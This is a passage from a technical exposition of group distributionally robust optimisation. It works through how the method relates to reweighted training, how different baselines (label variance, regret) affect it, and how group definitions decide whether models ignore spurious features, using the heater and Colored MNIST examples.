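At the solution, $M$ equals the largest adjusted risk. Next, give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_e$ and form the Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the constraints in one function:

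$$L(f,M,\lambda)=M+\sum_e\lambda_e\,\bigl(R_e(f)-r_e-M\bigr).$$

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the solutions of constrained problems like this one. If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet a technical requirement called a qualification condition, there are multipliers $\lambda_e\ge0$ for which the derivatives of $L$ are zero at the solution. The derivative with respect to $f$ gives

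$$\sum_e\lambda_e\nabla R_e(f^*)=0,$$

where $f^*$ is the solution. The baselines have dropped out because they are constants. This equation is what the proposition asserts.

Setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero gives $\sum_e\lambda_e=1$. Arjovsky and colleagues don't write this step out, but it is needed because their statement requires only non-negative weights, and setting them all to zero would satisfy it trivially. Non-negative weights that sum to one describe a mixture of the training domains.

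As before, a domain whose risk is below the ceiling has zero weight. In the heater example, the first domain's risk of 0.930 is below the ceiling of 0.952, so all the weight falls on the second domain.

Other weights would have made little difference. The risk formula is linear in $\sigma^2$, so the weighted risk is the same formula with $\sigma^2$ replaced by the weighted average

$$s=10\lambda_1+20\lambda_2,$$

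which lies between 10 and 20. The only stationary point is

$$a_1=\frac{1}{s+1},\qquad a_2=\frac{s}{s+1}.$$

Every weighting of the two domains therefore gives $X_2$ a coefficient between $10/11$ and $20/21$ (0.909 and 0.952). ERM with equal sample sizes is the case $s=15$. The coefficient would be zero only if $s$ were zero, but $s$ is at least 10 for every mixture of these domains. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that ERM and robust learning "would never discover the desired invariance".

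### What the proposition leaves open

The proposition alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it is equally true in cases where group DRO finds the stable predictor. Suppose the room follows the heater exactly, so that $Y=X_1$, and leave everything else as it was. The risk becomes

$$\sigma^2(1-a_1-a_2)^2+a_2^2,$$

which is zero at $(1,0)$ and positive everywhere else. The stable predictor is now the best model for every mixture, and group DRO selects it. Proposition 2 still holds. What has changed is that the thermometer no longer carries any information about $Y$ that the heater setting lacks.

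So the argument needs a second premise: every mixture of the training domains must favour some use of the unstable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues do supply it for their example, observing that any mixture of domains with large $\sigma^2$ leads to a large weight on $X_2$. The derivative of the risk at the stable predictor confirms this:

$$\frac{\partial R_{\sigma^2}}{\partial a_2}(1,0)=-2\sigma^2.$$

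The derivative of the risk with respect to the weight on $X_2$, evaluated at zero weight, is −20 in the first domain and −40 in the second. For a mixture of the domains, it is a weighted average of these two values, so it lies between −40 and −20. A small positive weight on $X_2$ therefore lowers the risk in both domains and in every mixture of them.

The same conclusion follows more directly without the proposition. The group DRO model has lower risk than the stable predictor in both training domains, 0.930 compared with 10 in one and 0.952 compared with 20 in the other. Any objective that improves whenever all the training risks fall must therefore rank it above the stable predictor. ERM with any positive weights and the worst-case objective, with or without baselines, both have this property, so the failure in this example is not caused by taking the maximum rather than the average.

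A method that finds the stable predictor must therefore use information other than the size of the training risks. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two older approaches that use such information, and both fail on the example.

Some domain adaptation methods look for features with the same distribution in every domain. The variance of $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$ is $\sigma^2[(a_1+a_2)^2+a_2^2]+a_2^2$, which changes with $\sigma^2$ unless both coefficients are zero, so the only linear feature that meets this requirement is the constant zero, which contains no information.

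The other approach, invariant causal prediction, looks for a set of features whose regression errors have the same distribution in every domain. The errors of the stable predictor have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so it fails that test. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a method of the same name that looks for an invariant predictor and allows the amount of noise to differ between domains.

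### When the loss is not convex

Proposition 2 is weaker for neural networks because, without convexity, a point with zero gradient may be a maximum or a saddle point instead of a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues note this in a remark on the proposition and give a small counterexample.

Their data consist of two equally common points, and the model has a single parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Ordinary training with any weights on the two points instead ends at one of two other parameter values, where the worst-case loss is 1.0.

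Słowik and Bottou give a case with explicit formulas. The losses in two domains, as functions of a single parameter $w$, are

$$C_1(w)=\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=\tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2.$$

The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The tiny positive number $\epsilon$ is included only to keep the minima finite. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $w=0$, where both are about 0.76. Their slopes there are equal and opposite, so the equal mixture has zero gradient, as Proposition 2 requires.

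But $w=0$ is a local maximum of that mixture. At $w=3$, leaving out the $\epsilon$ term, the losses are about 1.00 and −0.96, so their average is only 0.02. Training on the average therefore moves away from the group DRO solution and sacrifices one domain for the other. This happens because both curves bend downwards at $w=0$, so moving away from that point lowers one domain's loss by more than it raises the other's.

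The argument that group DRO is only reweighted ERM, and so must share its faults, therefore fails for neural networks. Comparing the risks directly still works, because it doesn't require convexity. If some network that uses the background has a lower worst-case training risk than every network that ignores it, then minimising the group DRO objective gives a network that uses the background.

### How close is group DRO to training on reweighted data?

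In their Theorem 1, Słowik and Bottou prove the conclusion of Proposition 2 without the qualification condition. The theorem also covers local minima of the group DRO objective, which matters because neural network training is rarely guaranteed to find a global minimum.

The proof uses the weighted averages of the domains' risk gradients at a local minimum. Suppose none of these averages is zero, and let $u$ be the shortest. Every gradient then has a positive component along $u$, so a small step in the direction $-u$ lowers the risk in every domain and therefore lowers the maximum. This is impossible at a local minimum, so some weighted average must be zero, and its weights define the mixture.

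The same reasoning turns the second premise of the heater argument into a general test. For any stable predictor, either the risk on some mixture of the training domains has zero gradient at that predictor, or a single small change to the predictor lowers the risk in every domain. If such a change exists, the predictor is not even a local solution of group DRO. The gradients of the separate domains are enough to check for one, without trying any mixtures.

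A second theorem extends the result to infinite families of distributions, such as those produced by all the changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice. It requires almost all of the distributions' probability to stay within a common bounded region. For these families, the distribution that matches the worst case may be a limit of mixtures rather than a mixture itself.

Theorem 3 gives a converse. If a model $w^*$ is a local minimum of the risk on some mixture of the domains, and each domain's baseline is set to the risk of $w^*$ there, then $w^*$ is also a local minimum of the worst case with those baselines. All the adjusted risks are zero at $w^*$, so a nearby model with a lower maximum would need a lower risk in every domain. Its risk on the mixture would then also be lower, which contradicts the assumption that $w^*$ is a local minimum.

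In the heater example, the ERM solution $(1/16,\,15/16)$ is therefore a worst-case solution when the baselines are 0.918 and 0.957. In this sense, ERM is a special case of robust learning, as Arjovsky and colleagues remarked. The remark is false in this example if the baselines are zero, because group DRO then picks a different model.

Theorems 1 and 3 are not exact converses, because Theorem 3 starts from a minimum of the mixture, while Theorem 1 guarantees only a stationary point. For convex losses, every stationary point is a minimum, so minimising a worst case with suitable baselines is equivalent to training on a suitable mixture. For other losses, a solution can be a stationary point of the mixture without being a minimum, as $w=0$ is in the $\tanh$ example.

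Słowik and Bottou doubt that this gap matters in practice. Their first reason concerns the algorithms people use, which typically alternate between training on a weighted dataset and raising the weight of the domains with the highest losses. In the simplest version, each round adds another copy of the worst domain's data to the training set.

On the $\tanh$ problem, such an algorithm starts in one of the mixture's two minima, where one domain has a high loss and the other a low loss. It raises the weight of the high-loss domain until that minimum disappears. Training then jumps to the other minimum and never settles at $w=0$. So even when the objective has a solution that no reweighting can produce, the usual algorithm won't find it.

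Their second reason is that large networks may seldom run into the problem. Along training paths, the measured loss surface is nearly flat in most directions, curves upwards in a few, and curves downwards only weakly. They call it "a safe bet" that extra parameters often remove the difficulty. This is a conjecture, and the $\tanh$ example shows it can't hold for every model.

Equal weights are not generally the right ones, as the $\theta$ example showed. Sagawa and colleagues tried them on real data by sampling every group equally often. On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal weighting does not seem to fail in every case, though. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, cite an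 unpublished result by David Lopez-Paz in which simple data rebalancing improved the worst-group performance of large networks as much as regularised group DRO did.

The effect of reweighting the domains depends on how much their best models differ. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier for a majority and a minority whose classes have different boundaries. ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while group DRO gets 83% and 82%. In their example, a change that helps one population harms the other, so the weights determine how the errors are divided between them. In the heater example, the best models for the two domains are almost the same, and both rely on the thermometer. Moving all the weight from one domain to the other changes the coefficient on $X_2$ by only 0.043.

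## Does subtracting each domain's difficulty fix the problem?

Subtracting each domain's difficulty keeps noisy domains from dominating, but it rarely stops a model from relying on an unstable feature. The method sets each baseline $r_e$ to match the domain's difficulty, then minimises the largest value of $R_e(f)-r_e$. In the heater example, where every baseline is zero, group DRO trains entirely for the second domain because the temperature there is slightly harder to predict, although that extra noise has nothing to do with which features are stable.

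### How a noisy domain takes over

Some domains are harder for reasons that training can't remove. One hospital may have imprecise instruments or order fewer tests. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* proves that recording extra tests for the same patients cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, provided the model can ignore them.

The $\theta$ example shows how such a difference affects group DRO. The label was always 0 in one domain and always 1 in the other, and group DRO predicted 0.5. Suppose we add noise with mean zero and variance $v$ to the labels of the second domain, which raises that domain's risk by $v$ whatever the prediction. The risks become $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2+v$, which are equal at $\theta=(1+v)/2$. With $v=0.5$ group DRO predicts 0.75, and once $v$ reaches 1 it predicts 1, as it would if trained on the second domain alone.

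Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend this to regression functions. If the inputs have the same distribution in every domain, the group DRO solution for squared error is a weighted average of the domains' own regression functions. For two domains with regression functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ and noise variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, equalising the risks gives $f_1$ the weight

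$$q=\frac12+\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2D},\qquad D=\mathbb E\bigl[(f_1(X)-f_2(X))^2\bigr],$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The noisier domain gets all the weight once the difference in noise reaches $D$. When the two regression functions are similar, $D$ is small and a slight difference in noise is enough.

Słowik and Bottou illustrate the practical problem with a domain whose images come from bad cameras. Group DRO improves performance slightly on that domain but greatly reduces it on all the others. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) describes a similar problem in studies that estimate treatment effects from several sites, where minimising the worst risk can overfit to a few noisy sites.

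### Comparing with a constant prediction

Meinshausen and Bühlmann use the variance of the label as the baseline. If the labels have mean zero, this variance is the risk of a model that always predicts zero. Subtracting the baseline from a model's risk leaves the negative of the variance the model explains, so minimising the largest adjusted risk maximises the smallest explained variance. Label noise adds the same amount to the risk and the baseline, so it cancels.

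One of their examples has two independent inputs with variance 1. The coefficient on the first is always 1, while the coefficient on the second, $\eta$, varies between −4 and 6. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives coefficients $(1,1)$, because $\eta$ averages 1. With equal noise everywhere, group DRO also gives $(1,1)$, because 1 is halfway between −4 and 6. The maximin fit is $(1,0)$, because compared with a coefficient of zero on the second input, a positive one increases the error where $\eta=-4$ and a negative one increases it where $\eta=6$.

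So changing the baseline does remove the unstable feature here. This loses some accuracy where $\eta=6$, because the fit $(1,0)$ explains 1 unit of variance and $(1,1)$ would explain 12. But where $\eta=-4$, the fit $(1,1)$ is 8 units worse than predicting zero.

Theorem 1 of Meinshausen and Bühlmann gives the general maximin solution for linear models when the inputs have the same variances and correlations in every domain. If each domain's coefficients are plotted as a point, the solution is the weighted average of these points that lies closest to the origin, with distance measured by the variance of the predictions. If the origin is one of these averages, the solution is zero, which they treat as a warning that a standard regression may be misleading.

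Adding another domain can only leave the maximin solution where it is or bring it closer to zero. The solution that minimises the worst noise-free error can move further from zero. Adding a domain with $\eta=100$ would raise its coefficient on the second input from 1 to 48, halfway between −4 and 100, while the maximin coefficient would stay at zero.

The comparison is with zero rather than with a better model, such as the pooled fit, because optimising against the pooled fit would just return the pooled fit. The pooled fit has the lowest risk on some mixture of the domains. Any other model has a higher risk on that mixture, so it must do worse than the pooled fit in at least one domain.

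### Comparing with the best achievable model

In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) instead minimise the largest regret, where a domain's regret is its risk minus the lowest risk achievable in that domain.

They show the benefit with two distributions and two candidate models. The label is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second. One model always predicts 0.3 and the other always predicts 0.6. Under squared error, the first model has risks of 0.04 and 0.29, and the second has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses the second model because its largest risk is lower. But 0.25 of each model's risk under the second distribution is noise that no model can remove. If regret is measured against the better of the two models under each distribution, the largest regret is 0.21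 for the model that DRO chooses and only 0.03 for the other, whose prediction is also closer on average to the two true means, 0.1 and 0.5.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where DRO arguably makes the better choice. Their example has three models, and the table uses 0.01 for a small quantity that they leave unspecified.

| Model | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
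|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks B and DRO picks C. Compared with B, model C gives up 0.01 in one domain and gains 0.5 in the other. Minimax regret makes the worse choice because model A's perfect score in domain 1 gives both B and C high regret there. Neither method would pick A, but removing it from the class makes minimax regret pick C. The regret baseline therefore depends on which models are in the class, including ones that do well in a single domain and badly elsewhere.

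They guarantee that if some model in the class has small regret under every distribution in the family, then with enough data their method finds a model that also does. Its worst regret over the family exceeds the best possible value by an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, or like $1/n$ for squared error and a convex class of models. The guarantee covers only distributions in that family, and it requires bounds on the loss and on how much any test distribution reweights the training data.

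A similar contrast appears when the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball rather than a set of domains. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) proves that minimising worst-case regret is minimax optimal there, while DRO can be worse by a factor that depends on the dimension. The regret method is expected to do better in this comparison, because the methods are judged by their regret. The paper's construction is more informative, because it shows that independent noise, which cancels from regret, still pushes DRO towards an inflated coefficient.

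### The baseline has to come from somewhere

Label variance is easy to estimate, but nobody knows the lowest achievable risk in advance. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a complete training problem at every step. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for convex losses that need less computation. The simplest trains a separate model on each domain, estimates each model's risk on fresh examples, and runs group DRO with these estimates as baselines.

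Their other method trains the separate models alongside the main one, so it can return a usable answer at any time. Early in training the separate models are poor, so the baselines are too high and the method underestimates the regrets. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks fast enough to keep the convergence rate almost optimal.

With little data, the bias may not shrink enough. If a domain's baseline is too high, the domain seems to have less room for improvement than it does, and training gives it too little weight. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* guards against this by estimating each group's baseline with nested cross-validation, which selects the model on one layer of held-out data and measures its loss on another. The method then lowers each estimate by a margin that reflects its uncertainty.

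On US health-survey data, where the groups had completed different parts of the assessment, replacing raw loss with excess loss (also called regret) lowered the worst group's loss from 0.547 to 0.541. But worst-group accuracy also fell, from 65.8% to 64.3%, and neither change was accompanied by a significance test. Among four cardiology hospitals, the safety margin cut the baseline of a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027, which is close to having no baseline. When each hospital used a separate set of features, the full method had a higher worst excess loss than all four competitors, 0.219 against 0.178 to 0.201. The unreliable baselines are a likely reason, though another part of the method also raised the excess loss in that setting.

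If every baseline is off by the same amount, the best model stays the same, because the error adds the same constant to every adjusted risk. Only errors that differ between domains matter, and they tend to be largest in small domains.

### No baseline is right in general

Even if each domain's best achievable error is known exactly, subtracting it is a value judgment. Suppose the best achievable error is 30% at one clinic and 2% at another, and a model errs on 31% and 5% of their patients, respectively. Measured by regret, the second clinic is worse off, at 3 points against 1. This ranking is sensible if the first clinic's cases are inherently ambiguous, but much less so if the clinic has poor equipment, because subtracting the baseline then means accepting the effects of that equipment.

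For this reason, Słowik and Bottou argue that no universal way of setting the constants ensures an acceptable result. Choosing the constants means stating which differences in performance are acceptable. They recommend starting with each domain's lowest achievable risk, but only after checking whether that risk is itself acceptable. If it isn't, no choice of constants will help, because a shared model can't beat the best model for that domain alone. The remedy is then better data or a better model.

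With no restriction on the domain weights, the minimax regret solution and the explained-variance version are both tractable. Wang and colleagues show that if the user uses prior knowledge about the future mix of domains to restrict the weights to a general convex set, finding the minimax regret solution becomes NP-hard, while the explained-variance version remains easy to compute.

### The heater example with different baselines

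Arjovsky and colleagues accept that well-chosen baselines stop noisy domains from dominating. The heater example shows how much the resulting models still rely on the thermometer.

The label variance is $2\sigma^2$, which is 20 in the first domain and 40 in the second. The first domain has less variance to explain, so it now determines the solution, which is the ordinary least squares fit for that domain, with a weight of $10/11$ on the thermometer.

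For regret, the baselines are the lowest achievable risks, $10/11$ and $20/21$. Any given $a_2$ does best in both domains with $a_1=1-a_2$, and the two regrets are then

$$11\left(a_1-\tfrac1{11}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad 21\left(a_1-\tfrac1{21}\right)^2.$$

The larger of these regrets is smallest when they are equal, at $a_1=1/\sqrt{231}\approx0.066$. The weight on the thermometer is then about 0.934, and the regret in each domain is about 0.007.

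| Baseline | $r_1,\ r_2$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Domain that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.952 | Second |
| Label variance | 20, 40 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.992 | First |
| Lowest achievable risk | 0.909, 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.916 | 0.959 | Both |
| Risk of the stable predictor | 10, 20 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.992 | First |

In the last row, each domain's baseline is the risk of the stable predictor, which is the answer we are looking for, and the method still fails. The stable predictor's adjusted risk is exactly zero in both domains, and putting some weight on the thermometer makes both adjusted risks negative.

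No other constants would do better. By Proposition 2, the constants affect the solution only through the mixture weights, and the solution for every mixture of these two domains relies heavily on $X_2$. The three standard baselines put weights of 1, 0 and about 0.42 on the second domain.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example gave a different result because its unstable coefficient changes sign across the training domains. Their baseline selects a mixture of those domains in which $\eta$ averages zero, so the second input is useless on that mixture. The heater example has no such mixture because the thermometer is useful in both domains.

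If no mixture of the training domains makes the unstable feature useless, the uncertainty set has to change. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to pooled least squares. The penalty is heavier for features that, when included, make the best predictions vary between domains. Under conditions that make the causal predictor identifiable, strengthening the penalty moves the fit continuously from the pooled solution to that predictor. They show that the penalised fit still maximises worst-case explained variance, but over a set of distributions that allows more change along unstable directions than along stable ones.

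## When does group DRO learn the stable feature?

With convex losses, the group DRO model is the best model for the least favourable mixture of its groups. It therefore ignores an unstable feature if, on that mixture, the feature adds no information about the label beyond the stable features. This requires that some mixture makes the unstable feature useless and that this mixture is a least favourable one.

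In the heater example, no mixture of the training domains makes the unstable feature useless. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example has such a mixture, but it isn't the least favourable one. If the coefficient on the second input is −4 in one domain and 6 in the other, the mixture that makes this input useless has a lowest achievable squared error of 24 plus the noise variance. The equal mixture has a lowest achievable error of 25 plus the noise variance, so group DRO fits the equal mixture.

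The choice of mixture is not a problem if the stable predictor has the same risk $c$ in every group. Its risk is then $c$ on every mixture, so the lowest achievable risk on any mixture is at most $c$. If a mixture makes the unstable feature useless, the stable predictor is the best model on it, so the lowest achievable risk is exactly $c$ and no other mixture is less favourable.

### The coloured-digit task

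Arjovsky and colleagues built a task with this property, called Colored MNIST, from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0 and digits 5 to 9 get 1. Flipping this label with probability 0.25 gives the final label. The colour is a copy of the final label, flipped with probability 0.1 in one training domain, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain. A colour value of 1 makes the digit red and 0 makes it green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses the same construction with 30,000 images in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain.

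The digit's shape is the stable feature because it matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time at test.

Although the inputs are images, the best possible predictor can be worked out by hand. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that a coloured image contains exactly the same information as the original figure and its colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) goes further and replaces the image with two bits. Let $s$ be $+1$ for digits 5 to 9 and $-1$ for the others, and let $z$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for green. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, which is nearly true of MNIST. For a given label, shape and colour go wrong independently, so Bayes' rule adds up their evidence:

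$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid s,z)}{P(y=0\mid s,z)}=s\,\log 3+z\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the colour's mismatch rate, the logarithms are natural, and $\log 3$ is the log of the 75-to-25 odds that shape is right. The weight on colour is $\log 9$ in the 10% domain and $\log 4$ in the 20% domain.

Mixing the two domains gives another domain of the same kind, whose mismatch rate is the weighted average of theirs, so the mixtures cover every rate from 10% to 20%. The label is hardest to predict when the rate is closest to 50%, so the least favourable mixture is the 20% domain alone. Group DRO returns the best predictor for that domain, with weight $\log 3$ on shape and $\log 4$ on colour. Since $\log 4$ is larger, the model predicts from colour whenever the two features disagree.

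The table gives the cross-entropy of three predictors, all with weight $\log 3$ on shape.

| Predictor | Weight on colour | 10% domain | 20% domain | Test domain (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 1.39 | 0.308 | 0.415 | 1.169 |
| ERM, equal sample sizes | 1.73 | 0.286 | 0.423 | 1.381 |
| Shape alone | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

Unlike in the thermometer example, group DRO relies on colour less than ERM does, because colour is less reliable in the harder domain. But both models still classify by colour, so both are right on 10% of the test images. As in the heater example, the group DRO model has a lower risk than the stable predictor in both training domains. Colour would have to mismatch the label about 34% of the time before shape alone had the lower cross-entropy.

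### Other training domains

When all training domains have mismatch rates below 50%, only the domain with the highest rate affects what group DRO learns. In the next table, one training domain stays at 10% while the other varies, and the test domain stays at 90%.

| Training rates | Least favourable rate | ERM's weight on colour | Group DRO's weight on colour | Group DRO's test accuracy | Group DRO's test cross-entropy |
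|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 20% | 1.73 | 1.39 | 10% | 1.169 |
| 10% and 30% | 30% | 1.39 | 0.85 | 75% | 0.887 |
| 10% and 40% | 40% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.700 |
| 10% and 60% | 50% | 0.62 | 0 | 75% | 0.562 |

With rates of 10% and 30%, group DRO's weight on colour falls below its weight of 1.10 on shape, so its decisions follow shape. ERM, which trains on an average rate of 20%, still follows colour. A modest change in one training domain raises accuracy from 10% to 75%.

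However, the group DRO model's confidence still depends on colour. When shape and colour disagree, the model gives the answer indicated by shape a probability of 56%, although that answer is right 96% of the time in the test domain. When they agree, it gives their shared answer a probability of 87.5%, although that answer is right only 25% of the time. Someone who used these probabilities, for instance to decide which cases to send to a doctor, would still be badly misled.

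If colour disagrees with the label in 10% of examples in one domain, the model's weight on colour reaches zero only if another domain has a disagreement rate of at least 50%. With rates of 10% and 60%, for example, a mixture with four-fifths of its weight on the 60% domain has an average rate of 50%, which makes colour useless for predicting the label. The training data must therefore include a domain where colour is unrelated to the label or usually disagrees with it, and two domains where the link is strong but varies in strength are not enough.

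### The same images in different groups

Suppose we pool the images from the 10% and 20% domains and divide them by label and colour into four groups. Shape is right 75% of the time in each group, so shape alone has a risk of 0.562 in all four. With equal weights on the groups, half of the red images and half of the green images have label 1. Colour is therefore useless on this mixture, which makes the mixture a least favourable one. Group DRO returns the predictor with weight $\log 3$ on shape and zero on colour.

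The images and the objective are the same as before, but the weights can now change the mix of data more. Colour mismatches the label in 15% of the pooled images, or about 9,000 of 60,000. Reweighting the two domains can only move that share between 10% and 20%, while reweighting the four groups can move it anywhere from zero to 100%.

The guarantee now also covers the test domain, which is a mixture with 45% of the weight on each of the two mismatched groups and 5% on each of the other two, so the risk there is at most 0.562. With the original domains as groups, the bound was lower, at 0.415, but the test domain lay outside the mixtures it covered and had a risk of 1.169. Trained networks come close to the calculated result. With groups defined by label and colour, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports a worst-group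 accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for ERM.

To learn the stable feature, group DRO needs groups defined by both label and colour. If the groups are defined by colour alone, 85% of the red images have label 1 whatever the group weights, so red remains equally strong evidence for label 1. If they are defined by label alone, 85% of the images with label 1 are still red. In this symmetric task, group DRO gives exactly the ERM predictor in both cases.

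Sagawa and colleagues always form groups by crossing the label with the suspected unstable feature, such as bird with background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the suspected feature is gender, which gives four groups. In MultiNLI, they cross the three labels with the presence or absence of negation words such as "never", which gives six. This choice of groups explains why group DRO can help on their tasks but fail when the groups are plain domains, as in the criticism by Arjovsky and colleagues.

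This approach requires someone to know which feature is unstable and record it for every training image. Arjovsky and colleagues want to find invariances that nobody has identified beforehand, using only the domain labels. A method that is given the colour of each digit solves an easier problem, so results from the two settings aren't directly comparable.

### Groups that miss the unstable feature

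What if the recorded colours are sometimes wrong? Suppose annotators make random mistakes in a share $\varepsilon$ of the images, regardless of label and digit. The groups recorded as mismatched then contain real mismatches, which are $0.15(1-\varepsilon)$ of the data, and matching images recorded wrongly, which are $0.85\,\varepsilon$. Reweighting can make colour useless only if at least half of the images in these groups are real mismatches. That requires

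$$0.15(1-\varepsilon)\ge 0.85\,\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon\le 0.15.$$

The annotations must therefore be wrong no more often than colour mismatches the label. This condition is hard to meet when mismatches are rare. If colour mismatches the label in only 1% of images, an annotation error rate of 2% is too high for group DRO to ignore colour completely.

However, mild violations have a limited effect. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, reweighting can reach a mismatch rate of at most 35%. The weight on colour is then 0.64, and the decisions still follow shape.

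Sagawa and colleagues ran an experiment on CelebA that fits this picture. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes as distractions (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face), which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the original groups and 37.8% for ERM.

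Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, looked for groupings that do much more harm. They start from an example with a binary unstable feature $S$, a binary label $Y$ and two groups of equal size:

| | Group 1, $S=0$ | Group 1, $S=1$ | Group 2, $S=0$ | Group 2, $S=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with $Y=0$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share with $Y=1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

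Putting more weight on group 2 weakens the link between $S=1$ and $Y=1$, because group 2 contains the exceptions. It also strengthens the link between $S=0$ and $Y=0$, because every example with $S=0$ in group 2 has $Y=0$. If both values of $S$ are equally common in each group and group 1 has weight $w$, the share with $Y=0$ is $1-w/2$ among examples with $S=0$ and $1/2-w/2$ among those with $S=1$. The difference is one half for every $w$, so reweighting the groups does not weaken the overall association between $S$ and $Y$.

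They built similar conflicts into real datasets. For CelebA they used two groups. One held most of the dark-haired men, 22,880 dark-haired women and 22,880 blonde women. The other held all 1,387 blond men, the same number of dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. For MultiNLI they split the negation words into two sets, "nobody" and "nothing", and "no" and "never". They then arranged three groups so that weakening one set's link with the contradiction label strengthened the other's.

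Another task was to classify tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. In one version, the imperfect groups were defined by dialect alone, as assigned by an automatic classifier. In another, the groups were eight clusters of similar tweets. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs, always measured on groups defined by both label and attribute.

| Task and imperfect groups | ERM | Group DRO, label-and-attribute groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | GC-DRO, imperfect groups |
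|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, two conflicting groups | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI, three conflicting groups | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets, by dialect | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |
| Tweets, eight clusters | 34.3% | 56.0% | 32.8% | 45.1% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO does about as well as ERM. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) objects that the groups in this work appear "somewhat unrealistic". That is fair for CelebA and MultiNLI, where Zhou and colleagues deliberately created the conflict, but less so for the tweets, since a practitioner without better labels might sort text by dialect or by cluster. Sorting by dialect alone repeats the mistake of grouping digits by colour alone.

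The CelebA result also needs a slightly different explanation from the two-group example. By the published counts, gender does not predict hair colour in a mixture with about 31% of the weight on the first group and 69% on the second, but this need not be the least favourable mixture. Even with all the weight on the second group, blond men make up only 2.7% of the data, so a model can misclassify most of them with little increase in its average loss. With the four exact groups, the weight on blond men can rise to 100%.

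Zhou and colleagues propose group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO) as a fix. It also reweights examples within each group, giving extra weight to those with the highest losses and selecting a smaller share of them in larger groups. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on CelebA, but average accuracy there falls to 89.3%, from 95.9% for ERM. The method still relies on exact group labels, which the experimenters used on the validation data to choose settings.

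High loss is also an imperfect sign of a neglected group. In the 20% domain of the coloured-digit task, the group DRO model has its highest losses on the 5% of images where neither shape nor colour matches the label. Giving those images more weight would train the model to rely less on both shape and colour.

If the problem is uncertainty about which group an example belongs to, the training objective can include that uncertainty. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, give the example of a landbird photographed against both land and water. Their method, PG-DRO, trains a classifier on a small labelled set to estimate the probability $\pi_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. Each example then counts towards several groups at once. Leaving out a correction for small groups, the objective is

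$$\min_f\max_g\;\frac{\sum_i \pi_{ig}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i \pi_{ig}}.$$

When every group probability is 0 or 1, PG-DRO is the same as group DRO. On CelebA, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0%, against 88.7% for group DRO, but the standard deviations over three runs were 0.9 and 1.5 points, so the gain may be due to chance. PG-DRO more clearly reduces the number of group labels needed. It still reached 89.4% with labels for only 988 images, whereas group DRO used labels for 182,637. Soft groups don't help with an unstable feature that nobody has thought of, because the small labelled set has to record that feature.

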